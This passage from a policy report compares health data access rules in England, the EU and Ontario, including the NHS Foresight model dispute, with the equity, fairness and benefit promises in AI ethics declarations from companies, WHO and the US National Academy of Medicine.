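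The regulation entered into force on 25 March 2025, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025). It applies in general from 26 March 2027, which is also the deadline for countries to name their access bodies. The rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029, but for some kinds of data, including genetic data, clinical trial data and data on the social and economic influences on health, they apply only from 2031. Bodies in countries outside the EU can join from 2035. For the first two years of secondary use, it may therefore be hard for users to check whether a model works as well for poor patients as for rich ones.

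Companies do not have to use the system. The regulation does not affect access that organisations agree by contract, so a hospital can still make a private deal like the Royal Free's with DeepMind, subject to data protection law. If access bodies are slow or strict, some companies will presumably go straight to the hospitals.

### Is avoiding inequity a requirement?

Neither the English guidance nor the European regulation makes equity a condition for using health data. Under the English guidance, evaluators consider inequality and reduce the risk of it. The European regulation prohibits certain harmful decisions, but its permit criteria do not cover who will gain or lose from a project.

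The European prohibitions would miss most of the ways in which reuse produces inequities. They concern what a user does with data obtained under a permit. Suppose a developer trains a model like the American cost algorithm on such data and sells it to hospitals. When a hospital uses the model to turn down a sick patient, it applies the model to its own records, and the developer makes no decision about anyone. Article 54 probably does not apply, although a court might disagree. A prohibition on detrimental decisions works best against an insurer or employer who intends to treat people worse, and the cost algorithm's developers had no such intention.

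An access body concerned about inequity can still attach "any specific conditions" to a permit. It might require a developer to report the model's errors for each group of patients. A country can also write a concern for inequity into its laws on research ethics, since the access body must check that any ethical assessment complies with national law. The Commission has until 26 March 2027 to set the standard application form, and TEHDAS2, a joint project of European countries preparing for the new system, has been drafting guidelines for access bodies. Adding a question about affected groups to the form or the guidelines would take little work. It is less clear whether an access body could refuse a permit because of a bad answer, since it must grant access to anyone who meets the criteria.

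International documents give equity more weight but have less force. The Health Data Governance Principles, which the civil-society coalition Transform Health published in 2022, had more than 200 contributors from over 130 organisations. The eight principles fall under three headings: protecting people, promoting the value of health data, and prioritising equity. Equity is an aim in its own right, as it was in Ontario, and includes sharing the benefits fairly as well as avoiding harm. But the principles are not binding, and they do not settle what an access body should do when a project would save lives overall but widen a gap between groups. The World Health Organization's 2026 guidance on the ethics review of AI-related health research is also advisory. It could matter more in Europe than its advisory status suggests, because ethics review is one of the few points at which the European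 system can take inequity into account.

### A readmission model under both tests

Suppose a company asks for the pseudonymised records of two million hospital patients. It wants to train a model that predicts which patients will be readmitted within 30 days of going home, so that nurses can visit them first. It will sell the model to hospitals.

| Question | English guidance | European regulation |
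|---|---|---|
| Is the purpose acceptable? | Yes, if patients or the NHS are likely to benefit | Yes, as research that trains an algorithm |
| Can the company have pseudonymised records? | Only if it can justify not using anonymous ones | Only if anonymous ones would not do |
| May it profit? | Yes, in proportion to the public benefit | Yes, without a stated limit |
| Can patients refuse? | Sometimes, because the national opt-out has exemptions | Yes, for permits issued after they object |
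| What if the model might widen a gap? | The company reduces the risk and the evaluator weighs the rest | The criteria do not cover this |
| What happens after approval? | Further evaluations, and access can end if no benefit is likely | The company publishes results and faces penalties for breaches |

The company would probably succeed in both England and the EU. In England it would have to address price, because in the case study on the hospital tool, which this application closely resembles, the evaluators seek reassurance that the NHS would pay a fair one. In the EU it would wait up to three months for a decision, up to three more for the hospitals to supply the data, and about another two before it could start work. Extensions could increase the total from eight months to 14.

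The request for pseudonymised records should be challenged under either test. The company needs to link each patient's discharge to any later admission, but the hospitals could do that themselves and supply one row per patient, with an age band, a few diagnoses and whether the patient was readmitted. If those rows were truly anonymous and the model worked nearly as well with them, the company should not receive more detailed data.

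The most serious problem with the project is its use of readmission as the target. Suppose that in both a city and a remote district, 200 of every 1,000 patients get seriously worse within a month of going home. In the city, 180 of them return to hospital. In the remote district, only 120 do, because the hospital is three hours away, and the others stay at home or die. A model that predicts readmission perfectly will rate the remote patients as a third less risky, and the nurses will visit people in the city. The model would miss patients like Ali, who lives alone in the countryside.

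An English evaluator who took the question about inequalities seriously could find this problem. The company could fix it fairly easily by adding deaths to the target, comparing remote patients with city patients who were equally ill when they went home, and reporting the results before any hospital bought the model. Because the company could reasonably take these steps, the anti-inequity condition requires them, and so, on a fair reading, does the English guidance. A European access body could write the same steps into the permit, but only on its own initiative. If it did not, the company could follow every rule and still sell a model that directed help to the wrong people.

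The last obstacle is exporting the trained model, because the European rules let users download only non-personal data from the secure environment. A readmission model with a few hundred parameters is fairly easy to check, but a very large model can memorise parts of its training data, which makes it much harder to show that it contains no patient's history. England faced this problem, among several others, with Foresight.

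### What Foresight was and who approved it

Researchers at University College London and King's College London built Foresight, a generative AI model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history, much as ChatGPT predicts the next word in a sentence. They trained an early version on data from 1.5 million patients at King's College Hospital, according to the project slides *UK AI 2025* (2025). For the national version, they used records of about 57 million people in England.

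According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the records ran from November 2018 to December 2023 and had no names attached. They contained more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, such as admissions, diagnoses and prescriptions. The researchers worked inside NHS England's secure data environment, and the model stayed there. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power but could not see the data or the model.

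The project could reasonably claim to serve the public good. Its announcement, NIHR Biomedical Research Centre at UCLH's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, raised the prospect of earlier treatment that might save lives. On equity, NHS England pointed out that data on the whole population include minority groups and people with rare diseases, whom smaller datasets often miss. This is the best reason for wanting everybody's records.

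The difficulty with Foresight was permission, because GPs had supplied some of the records early in the pandemic for COVID-19 purposes only. In 2020 the NHS had approved a broad project on heart disease and COVID-19, run by the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, which is part of the research charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK). The centre's own board then approved individual studies within that project, including Foresight, which began in 2023. NHS England called the approval process rigorous and noted that members of the public had taken part in it.

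GPs' representatives learned about the model after the announcement in May 2025. The RCGP (2025), the professional body for GPs, said it wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data beyond its scope, "in this case to train an AI programme". A joint committee of the RCGP and the British Medical Association asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the Information Commissioner. NHS England told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that it had agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it.

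### The case against Foresight

The fullest criticism is *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint that the privacy campaign group medConfidential wrote for the Information Commissioner. NHS England had promised that an independent advisory group would review projects, and that a panel including GPs' representatives would also review any that used GP data. medConfidential found no mention of Foresight in either group's minutes. It also found that NHS England's public register described the umbrella project but not Foresight, and it counted more than 100 other projects that had gone through the centre's board in the same way.

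NHS England's next actions support much of this. According to medConfidential's account of the minutes, in June 2025 NHS England suspended Foresight and ended the centre's power to approve new projects. The advisory group then reviewed the projects that the centre had approved but that had not started, and declined to support most of them. It later received revised versions of eight more favourably, but warned that anything published from them had to arise from COVID-19 purposes. The centre's approval process reached such different decisions from the official one that it was not a good substitute, even if it had made sense in the emergency of 2020.

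The complaint also disputes the claim that personal information had been "stripped away". The records were pseudonymised but kept the dates of events. Someone could probably identify a woman who has given birth three times from those three dates alone, and then find everything else in her record. Luc Rocher, a data privacy researcher at Oxford quoted by ZME Science, thought that protecting privacy in powerful generative models was an unsolved problem, and that models like this should stay under strict NHS control. Foresight did stay under NHS control, which counts strongly in its favour. medConfidential accepts this and thinks the project could have been done safely by the agreed route.

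Patients had only partial control over the use of their data. ZME Science reports that the researchers excluded people who had told their GPs not to share their records, but that this opt-out did not cover data from hospital visits, vaccinations or national registries. Once the model had been trained, no one could remove a patient's data from it.

Some of medConfidential's charges are weaker. The researchers do not seem to have hidden the restriction to COVID-19, although medConfidential later wrote that the project's publicity had barely mentioned it until the row began. Digital Health's *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025) stated on 8 May, weeks before the pause, that the model was limited to COVID-19 research, and the project's slides include the same restriction.

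It is harder to say whether the researchers kept to the permission. They could say that they were studying the direct and indirect effects of the pandemic and only hoped to allow wider uses later. NHS England's case study lists research beyond COVID-19 as a future aim. But the slides also describe a model that can estimate the likelihood of any outcome in its vocabulary. Restricting what researchers ask of such a model does not make it specific to COVID-19, and most of what it learned from the GP records would be just as useful for predicting heart attacks. A permission written for individual studies is poorly suited to a study that produces a general tool, as Rozenblit and colleagues argued about model training in general. The GPs had good reason to think that they had not agreed to such a model.

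### Where Foresight stands

The project was still paused according to the latest account, medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, written after the researchers posted a paper about Foresight in August 2026. medConfidential reports that the Information Commissioner found NHS England, not HDR UK, legally responsible for the data, which left the complaint against HDR UK without a basis. According to medConfidential, the Commissioner also accepted that Foresight was a COVID-19 project, because NHS England had taken HDR UK's word for it. The investigation report does not seem to be public. medConfidential thinks the new paper contradicts HDR UK's defence, because it gives the centre as the first contact for people who want access to the data. The centre's power to approve projects through its own board is better evidence that it was making real decisions than a contact address, which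 proves little by itself.

In the passage of the paper that medConfidential quotes, the researchers explain that they had trained several versions of Foresight and begun to evaluate their predictions when the pause came, but had not yet asked to export the results. Any results would have had to pass a privacy check before leaving the secure environment, so people outside could have known little about the benefits. No checked results were available when NHS England wrote that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits" and two cabinet ministers praised it. This is normal for early research, and an approval can rest only on expected benefit, but it is still a reason to describe the benefits more cautiously.

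Equity also has to be tested, because including everyone in the training data makes it possible to build a model that works for minorities but doesn't guarantee it. medConfidential says the paper's list of datasets omits the NHS collection that gives the best available estimate of each person's ethnicity. If the researchers relied on the poorer ethnicity codes in ordinary records, such a test would be less reliable. Nearly all of the public argument has been about who gave permission rather than whether the model would help the patients whom the NHS serves worst.

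Foresight therefore meets the public-good condition on its expected benefit, but nobody can yet say whether it meets the anti-inequity condition. The expected benefit does not make up for the broken approval process, because if patients and GPs supply data for one purpose and then read in the news that it was used for another, fewer of them will agree next time. European rules might have prevented this dispute. The researchers would have needed a permit from the access body itself, which would have published their application soon after receiving it, and GPs could have objected two years earlier. But the access body would have had no duty to ask about ethnicity either.

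medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) proposes that researchers test large models inside the secure environment and take out only what they learn, for example that a certain drug works better for certain patients. This would protect privacy well and let other doctors check and challenge the findings, but it suits research better than care. A hospital that wants a prediction about a patient needs to run the model on that patient's record, so either the model has to leave the secure environment or the record has to enter it.

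### The Health Data Research Service

The rules that constrained Foresight are changing. medConfidential reports that the government authorised wider reuse of the pandemic GP records in 2026, so a similar project might now be lawful without a link to COVID-19. The government has also set up a Health Data Research Service, which is separate from HDR UK, to give researchers a single point of access to health data from across the UK. The prime minister announced it in April 2025 as a joint venture with the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity.

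The service has begun by funding outside projects. HDRS's *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026) announced £7.2 million for eleven projects in December 2026. One will link 750,000 heart scans to patients' other records to identify the groups most at risk of heart disease. Another will compare children's treatment across fourteen hospitals. Researchers will need approval and will work in secure environments. Projects like these could reveal unmeasured inequities, which would be better for equity than only avoiding new ones.

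In her *Annual report 2024-25* (2025), Nicola Byrne, the National Data Guardian, describes urging the government to put public benefit at the heart of the service's decisions, to assess commercial gains openly and to be clear about charges. Her summary of this advice does not mention inequity. She also warns that the national opt-out, which more than three million people have used since 2018, has so many exemptions that it no longer does what many of them believe it does. The government is working on a replacement.

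A single point of access makes the wording of the application form unusually important. If applicants must state on the form which groups their project might serve badly and what they will do about it, every team that wants national data will have to consider this before starting work. At present, that depends on whether a committee member happens to raise the question.

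## What AI ethics declarations say, compared with health data principles

An AI ethics declaration is a public statement of principles for developing or using AI, issued by a company, research institution, professional body or government. A company that applies for health records has often published one, and its promises about fairness, benefit and privacy can sound much like the tests that a data access body applies. The resemblance is partly misleading, because health data principles cover the use of records for any purpose, including AI, while most AI declarations concern how a system behaves, regardless of where its data came from.

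### Surveys of the declarations

The best-known survey of AI ethics declarations, by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) in *Artificial Intelligence*, covers 84 documents, 88% of them published after 2016. Companies issued the most (19), followed by government agencies (18), research institutions, international bodies, professional societies and charities. The United States produced 20 and the United Kingdom 14, but no African or South American country had produced its own. A few dealt with health, including those from the Royal College of Physicians and the American Medical Association.

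Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice or fairness in 68, privacy in 47, beneficence (doing good) in 41 and solidarity in only six. The writers meant very different things by these terms. Jobin and colleagues counted a document under justice if it mentioned bias, equality, access, redress or any of about a dozen related ideas, so a promise to test for bias counted as much as a demand to share the gains from AI. Most writers were concerned with fairness and avoiding bias. Jobin and colleagues cite eight documents on fair access to data and four on fair access to AI's benefits.

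Beneficence was even vaguer, because many documents mentioned it but few defined it. Companies tended to write about benefits to customers, while other issuers named society, humanity or the planet. Mentions of solidarity usually concerned workers who might lose their jobs. Hardly any issuers seem to have used the term in the sense that matters for health data, where patients accept a small burden so that researchers can help others like them.

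*Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022) later reviewed 200 documents in six languages, nearly a third of them from 2018. Governments and companies produced 48% of them. Almost all (98%) contained guidance that was not legally binding, and only 27% offered practical tools, such as a self-assessment questionnaire or a method for reducing bias. The leading principles were much the same as in 2019, with safety and reliability added, but their definitions still varied. The Internet Society tied fairness to social and economic opportunities for everyone, while a set of New Zealand principles tied it to avoiding unjust harm, which a company could do without sharing anything.

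The content also depends on who writes the document. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) compares 54 documents from public bodies, 26 from companies and 32 from non-governmental organisations, a group that includes universities. Out of 25 possible topics, companies covered 12 on average, public bodies 16.6 and non-governmental organisations 15.5. Some of this gap comes from length, since company documents averaged 14 pages and the others about 40. Companies discussed the topics they covered in roughly as much depth as the other groups did. But they concentrated on problems that seem to have a technical fix, such as bias, and wrote about three-quarters of their documents with little outside participation.

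Schiff and colleagues scored bias and inequality as separate topics because many documents treated them separately. The distinction matters for health data because a hospital can remove the bias from a risk score without changing the inequality between two districts.

AI ethics may neglect solidarity partly because of where it got its ideas. An earlier review that Schiff and colleagues cite found that 47 AI principles fitted under the four traditional principles of bioethics (autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice) plus one about explaining how a system works. Chassang, Béranger and Rial-Sebbag (2025), in *The Emergence of AI in Public Health Is Calling for Operational Ethics*, point out that clinical ethics applies those four principles to identifiable patients, whereas public health ethics deals with whole populations and the groups within them. The American Public Health Association's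 ethics code for the field includes interdependence and solidarity among its values. Secondary use of health data nearly always concerns populations, so it has more in common with public health than with treating individual patients.

All three surveys predate ChatGPT, which makes them a poor guide to what companies promise now.

### What three companies promise

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive set out the company's current principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026): democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Bias and privacy, two of the most common subjects in the older documents, do not appear. Altman is more concerned with who will control AI and who will share in the wealth it creates. He promises to resist the concentration of power in a few hands and suggests that governments may need new economic models so that everyone can share in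 the gains.

This view is about distribution, so in one respect it is closer to the anti-inequity condition than a promise to remove bias would be. But it concerns the whole economy. Altman expects prosperity to spread because everyone will have cheap and capable AI, and he sets no test that a particular product must pass to count as benefiting the public.

OpenAI's *Keeping Patients First* (2026), a set of proposals for American policymakers, is more specific about health data. OpenAI wants patients to be able to gather their records from every provider and direct them to AI tools. American law already forbids many providers from obstructing patients' access to their electronic records, a practice known as information blocking. OpenAI would extend the ban to all providers, including laboratories and pharmacies that take no part in government programmes, and would give patients similar rights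 over appointment details and data from wearable devices. The company has an obvious interest in these changes, since its health products become more useful as patients add records.

Most of the uses OpenAI describes are primary, because patients want help with their own care. Training a company's model on their records is secondary use. OpenAI proposes that makers of consumer health tools give users meaningful control and be open about whether and how they train on the data, but it does not propose that the training should serve the public.

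Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) reported in January that OpenAI's health product excluded health conversations from training by default. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated in November, covers the feature that connects health accounts to ChatGPT and refers users to the general privacy policy for everything else. Someone who types their symptoms into an ordinary chat may not realise that different terms apply.

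Patient-directed access also bypasses the data access body. If ten million patients each sent their records to one company, it would hold a larger collection than most health systems, and nobody would have assessed whether its use was likely to benefit the public. If the patients understood what they were agreeing to, they could not complain that the company had exposed them to a risk without asking. But the company could also draw conclusions about similar people who never agreed, and the patients' agreement would not protect them.

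OpenAI does discuss who should gain. It proposes trials of AI in public insurance programmes and public hospitals, with published results on patients' costs, waiting times and health, so that any savings reach patients. It also warns against benefits "concentrated among large health systems, insurers, or pharmaceutical companies", but does not include AI companies in that list.

OpenAI cites a study of more than 155,000 adults eligible for HIV prevention drugs as evidence that AI can reach people whom the health system serves badly. Encouragingly, 80% of the patients who used a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology came from racial and ethnic minorities. Users also started the drugs at three times the rate of non-users, but this is hard to interpret because people who choose to chat about a drug are probably more inclined to take it anyway.

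Google and Microsoft have published principles that read more like the older documents. Google's *AI Principles* have three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The company promises to develop models whose "likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks", to avoid unfair bias, to promote privacy and to make breakthroughs broadly available. It hopes to speed up discovery in medicine, among other fields, but the principles do not cover access to health data. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) confirms that Google still uses them.

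Google's comparison of benefits with risks looks a lot like the one English evaluators make, but Google assesses its own work. Its comparison also uses an overall total, which can be large even if one group gets all the benefit and another bears the risk.

Microsoft's *Principles and approach* lists fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Under fairness, the company asks how a system might allocate opportunities, resources and information fairly among "the humans who use it". This is a good question to ask of the American cost algorithm, which allocated resources, but it leaves out the patients whom the algorithm scored, because the hospital was the user. Microsoft's broader statement that AI systems should treat all people fairly includes those patients, so it is a better starting point for developers. Like Google, Microsoft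 does not address who should have access to health records.

### WHO and the National Academy of Medicine

Health organisations have written declarations that deal with data more directly. The World Health Organization issued six principles for AI in health in 2021, and ITU (2022), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, republished them. The principles are to protect human autonomy; promote well-being, safety and the public interest; make AI transparent and understandable; make people answerable for it; ensure inclusiveness and equity; and keep AI responsive and sustainable.

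Two of WHO's principles for AI, equity and autonomy, overlap with health data principles. WHO explains equity as the widest possible fair use of AI and access to it, regardless of income, sex, race and other characteristics, so it covers who gets the technology as well as how it treats them. Autonomy extends to patient records. According to The Hippocratic Post's *WHO's 6 guiding principles for AI in health*, which reprints WHO's explanation, privacy and confidentiality need protection and patients must give valid informed consent through suitable data protection laws. Taken literally, that would rule out most opt-out systems, including England's, though the reference to data protection laws leaves governments some discretion.

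WHO has since added guidance on regulation and on large AI models that handle text, images and other kinds of data. BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health* lists both. The latest addition is the guidance on ethics review for researchers, ethics committees and funders, which WHO (2026) announced in September.

The US National Academy of Medicine's *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025) is the closest of these documents to the health data principles. It contains ten principles and six commitments, which the academy offers as a reference point for organisations writing their own rules. The principle headed "Secure" combines privacy and security with the idea of health data as "a fully protected core utility for the common good". This resembles both the Ontario council's view of data as a shared resource and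 the proposed utility for lung scans, although the academy does not say who would run such a utility or what it would charge.

One of the code's commitments is to distribute both benefit and risk equitably. To do this, the National Academy of Medicine recommends standard measures of bias, and incentives and support for organisations that could not otherwise afford AI. The code therefore covers both parts of the problem, which Schiff and colleagues found other writers treating separately. It also gives tasks to eight groups, including developers, patients, health systems and federal agencies. When the academy consulted on a draft, most respondents found it clear and relevant, but only about half thought it was sufficient to focus attention and action on the problems they expected.

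### Five points of comparison

The table compares these declarations with the health data principles of Ontario, England and the European Union.

| Question | Company principles | WHO and the National Academy of Medicine | Health data principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do they govern? | AI systems | AI systems, with some provisions on data | Uses of records, with or without AI |
| Whom do they address? | Mainly the company's own staff, and its customers | Developers, health services and governments, among others | Data holders, access bodies and applicants |
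| Must benefit reach the public? | As a general aim | Yes, as a principle for AI in health | Yes, for each use, though the European test is weak |
| What does fairness mean? | No unfair bias (Google, Microsoft) or widely shared gains (OpenAI) | Both | Mainly no worse inequity between groups; Ontario also seeks to reduce it |
| Can failing to use data be a wrong? | Only in OpenAI's proposals, when a provider denies patients their own records | Not stated, though the academy wants data to serve the common good | Yes in Ontario; England counts the risks of not using data |

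Of the 84 documents in the 2019 survey, 24 were for the issuer's own members or staff and 13 named no audience. An organisation that writes principles for itself has to restrain itself, whereas a data access body controls data that applicants need and can set conditions before releasing it. The body has the most leverage just before release, and less once an applicant has a trained model.

It is reasonable to ask how each reuse of health data benefits the public, because patients gave their information in confidence and each reuse exposes them to some risk. A company that does a great deal of good elsewhere is still not entitled to use hospital records for something useless. This test may look unfair to companies because it is stricter than what people expect of software in general, where a harmless video game is acceptable even if it doesn't serve the public good. For a company's whole range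 of products, a general aim of benefiting humanity is perhaps all one can reasonably ask.

A model can treat groups equally without distributing its benefits fairly, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a tool for detecting eye disease is right 90% of the time in cities and 80% of the time in villages, where the pictures are poorer. The tool is biased by the usual tests. But if the cities already had specialists and the villages had none, it may prevent more blindness in the villages and narrow the gap. Someone who cared only about bias might withdraw the tool, but under the anti-inequity condition the villages could keep it, as long as the developer did what it reasonably could to address the poorer pictures.

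The last row of the table reflects a difference in duties. Nobody thinks Microsoft wrongs old people by not building a model of falls, but if a hospital turns away a sound study of a dangerous drug, its own patients go on taking the drug. The older AI declarations said little about such omissions. Jobin and colleagues found about 50% more references to avoiding harm than to doing good, and found that the declarations were mainly concerned with preserving privacy in spite of AI. They also noticed a conflict, which few of the documents resolved, between developers' need for larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias and the aim of giving individuals more control over their data.

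OpenAI's position on information blocking is a partial exception. It treats withholding data as a wrong, but only to patients who request their own records. The study of falls needs records from thousands of people who have made no such request. A right to one's own data would help the university team only if enough patients agreed to exercise it on the team's behalf, which would reintroduce selection bias.

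### An accurate model that few hospitals can buy

Suppose a company trains a model on public hospital records from a whole province. The model warns doctors when a patient is likely to die of a treatable infection, and it is equally accurate for every group. The licence is so expensive that only hospitals in better-off districts buy it. Deaths there fall from 10 to 6 per 1,000, while in the worse-off districts they stay at 20. The gap grows from 10 to 14 per 1,000, even though the model is not biased.

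A developer who tested the model for unfair bias, as Google and Microsoft promise to do, would find nothing wrong. Google's aim of making breakthroughs broadly available and OpenAI's warning about large health systems are both reasons against charging the full price. But neither company has committed to affordable licences for poor hospitals, so a manager could probably defend the full price under either set of principles.

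The price violates WHO's equity principle because access depends on a district's wealth. It also conflicts with the National Academy of Medicine's commitment to distribute benefits fairly. But the academy makes federal agencies responsible for supporting poorly resourced hospitals, so the company need not lower its price. Taxpayers would then pay for both the records and the model.

An access body that applied the two conditions could address the price of a company's product before the company received any data. Refusing the project would be levelling down, but it could require cheap licences for the poorest hospitals. English evaluators already consider the price. A European access body can attach conditions to a permit, but they probably could not cover what a company later charges for its product.

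The data principles are limited here because the province's access body can influence the price only when the company needs the public's records, and companies may need them less if they find other sources. If the company had bought its training data from private clinics abroad, it could sell the same model at the same price with the same result, and the access body would have no say, though WHO's principle would still apply.

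### A waiting-list analysis without AI

A regional health authority wants to know who waits longest for a hip replacement. An analyst takes the pseudonymised records of 8,000 patients and uses a spreadsheet to work out the typical wait in each district. It is 22 weeks in the richest district and 41 in the poorest. The authority moves two surgeons to the poorest district.

AI declarations do not apply because no AI is involved, but health data principles apply in full. The authority is using patients' records for something other than their care, probably without asking them, so it should be able to explain why this benefits the public and why the analyst needs data on individuals. It seems able to do both. The analysis also goes further than the anti-inequity condition requires by helping to reduce an inequity.

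Planning from a spreadsheet can repeat the cost algorithm's mistake without any machine learning. Suppose the authority had sent its surgeons to the district with the longest waiting list. A waiting list contains only people whom a doctor has referred, so a district with plenty of doctors will tend to have a long one. In a district with few doctors, many people with painful hips may never be referred. The surgeons would then go to the district with better access to care.

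It is not always clear whether a declaration applies. If the analyst used a simple statistical formula to forecast next year's waits, some people would call it AI and others would not. Corrêa and colleagues included statistics-based learning and data science in their definition, but found that only 111 of the 200 documents explained what they were about. The same forecast could fall under one organisation's principles and outside another's. Patients are affected in the same way whatever the method is called, which is a good reason to base the rules on how their records are used.

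Refusing the analysis could also do harm. If the hospitals withheld the records for fear of breaking privacy law, patients in the poorest district might go on waiting 41 weeks without anyone knowing. The Ontario working group had cases like this in mind when it called blanket refusal unethical. A principle about how AI systems should behave cannot cover a decision not to analyse the data.

### Responsibility for the trained model

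Health data principles lose much of their force once a trained model leaves the secure environment, and AI ethics declarations seldom address where the training data came from. Rozenblit and colleagues argue that governance should cover the model as well as the data, which they call a move from data stewardship to model stewardship.

Rozenblit and colleagues build on the chain of trust, an idea from the 2007 NCVHS report that responsibility for health data should pass with the data from one organisation to the next. Training a model breaks this chain. The data may go from a hospital to a company that combines records, then to a developer, whose product is used in hospitals that never handled any of the records. Rozenblit and colleagues imagine a model trained on records from five health systems but used in 50, and ask who would be answerable for it. The five may have contracts with the developer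 about their data, but those contracts probably give the other 45 no way to find out whether the model suits their patients.

Better records would solve only part of the problem, because a teaching hospital and a community hospital with perfect records might still treat sepsis differently, and a model trained at one would learn that hospital's practices. Rozenblit and colleagues recall an old rule of medical informatics that people should use data only for the purpose they collected it for. The rule is too strict to follow literally, but its warning matters more for a model than for a single study.

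They propose four minimum requirements:

- **Provenance:** the developer documents where the training data came from, so that users know which patients and which kinds of practice the model reflects.
- **Testing elsewhere:** the model passes tests at other institutions before anyone uses it outside the setting it was trained in.
- **Monitoring:** somebody keeps checking the model as clinical practice changes.
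- **Accountability:** responsibility follows the model throughout its life and does not end with the source of the data.

Rozenblit and colleagues want provenance and testing to be preconditions for using AI in patient care, much as regulators require evidence that a drug works. They consider all four requirements technically feasible, since other regulated fields already have similar ones, but wonder whether anyone has the will to impose them. Their paper is a short commentary and reports no trial of the scheme.

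The requirements would have helped with some of the failures described earlier. Hospitals would probably have learned sooner how badly the Epic Sepsis Model performed if it had been tested independently before they installed it. A rural hospital could have seen from the provenance record that a model was trained only on data from city patients.

The cost algorithm is a harder case because it predicted costs accurately, so testing it at several institutions might have confirmed that it worked as intended at each one. The requirement to test a model elsewhere should therefore include checking that it predicts what patients need, not just what its developer chose to predict.

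None of the four requirements concerns price or public benefit, either, so the infection model that only rich hospitals can afford could satisfy all of them. Model stewardship is a good way to find out whether a model is safe and accurate where people use it, but a data holder would still have to settle who can afford the model, preferably in the agreement that gives the developer access to the records.

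Testing also costs money, which could favour large companies over university teams. Small hospitals may have too few patients to produce a reliable result, and a model developed elsewhere is most likely to fail for those patients. A shared testing service would help with both problems, and the utility that Mulshine and Pyenson propose for lung scans could provide one for images.

Accountability for the life of the model is probably the hardest requirement to meet, since a model can outlast the company that made it. If a developer goes bankrupt, as 23andMe did, hospitals using its model might be left with software that nobody maintains. The data access agreement could name an organisation to take over the monitoring, and require hospitals to stop using the model if nobody monitors it.

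## Whether declarations change what organisations do

A hospital that adopted Rozenblit and colleagues' four requirements could later drop them without breaking any law, and a company can do the same with its AI principles. Such promises may still change what people do if those people believe in them or fear the embarrassment of breaking them. The evidence so far suggests that publishing principles does little by itself and that most of the change in behaviour comes from enforcement.

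### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

AI principles closely resemble the four traditional principles of medical ethics, which have influenced doctors. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, doubts that principles will work as well for AI, because medicine has four things that AI development lacks: a common aim backed by duties to patients, professional norms, proven methods of applying principles, and ways of holding people to account. Health data work has some of these four things.

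Doctors share the aim of making patients healthier, and their fiduciary duties require them to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient, and companies owe their main duties to shareholders. An engineer who wants to spend a month testing a model on rural patients therefore has to justify the cost. In health data work, the hospital that releases the records owes the patients a duty of confidence, but the company that receives them has no clinical relationship with those patients. A model may also affect people who are not in the records, and the hospital has no duty to them. For example, a model trained on an Ontario hospital's records may fail a woman in Lisbon.

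Medicine's norms developed over centuries, often after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code followed the Nazis' human experiments, and the American Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study and other abuses. AI developers come from many fields with no such shared history, and they may never see the people their decisions affect. Researchers who reuse health records inherit much of the medical tradition, including ethics committees and confidentiality. However, that tradition developed around physical risks, so it helps researchers protect individual participants more than it helps them notice when a model will serve a whole district badly.

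Doctors seldom have to work out from first principles what justice requires, because they can rely on hospital policies, ethics committees and earlier cases. AI developers have to decide for themselves what "fair" means, and Mittelstadt warns that people who agree on the word may disagree about how to apply it. Health data bodies have application forms and review committees, but the dispute over Foresight's approval showed that these methods are not always reliable.

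Health data work differs most from AI development in accountability. A negligent doctor can lose their licence, whereas a programmer expelled from a professional society can go on programming. People who misuse health records face consequences closer to the doctor's. The European regulation provides for large fines, and an American university dismissed a researcher who had broken the terms of his access to genetic data. But these penalties are for misusing records. A patient overlooked by a badly designed model would struggle to hold anyone responsible, and might never know it had happened.

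*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends Mittelstadt's argument by asking who could be held to standards for AI, given that its developers are not an organised profession. For health data, the holder of each record and the user named in each permit can be held to standards, at least until the data are released. Mittelstadt's argument therefore applies less to the reuse of records than to AI in general, but it applies almost as strongly once a company has a trained model.

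### What principles can do without binding anyone

Defenders of principles reply that this argument overlooks how principles influence a profession's culture. Medical schools repeat "Do no harm" because it affects how students see their work, even though it does not tell a doctor whether to help a dying patient end her life, and hardly any doctor needs telling not to hurt patients on purpose. Rules cannot cover every situation, and people follow a rule better when they accept its purpose. A doctor can follow the rule on consent by just collecting a signature, but one who cares about patients' autonomy also makes sure that the patient understands the operation.

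The same is probably true of a permit that requires a developer to report its model's errors for each group. A team will fill in the form either way, but it will look for groups the form left out only if it cares about the results.

Principles can also give legislators and public buyers a starting point. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude AI models, argues that its voluntary safety policy of 2023 did this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and California, New York and the European Union have since started to require such documents from the developers of the most advanced models. Anthropic is judging its own influence, and legislators had other sources, but the voluntary policies at least showed that companies could write such documents. Similarly, a hospital buying software could take its tender questions from the National Academy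 of Medicine's code.

Mittelstadt worries about the opposite effect, that a company's promise to regulate itself gives politicians a reason not to pass laws. Which effect occurs probably depends on whether the promise is specific enough for a legislator to copy. A commitment to publish error rates for each group of patients would be easy to turn into law, unlike a statement such as "We value fairness".

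### Tests of codes and promises

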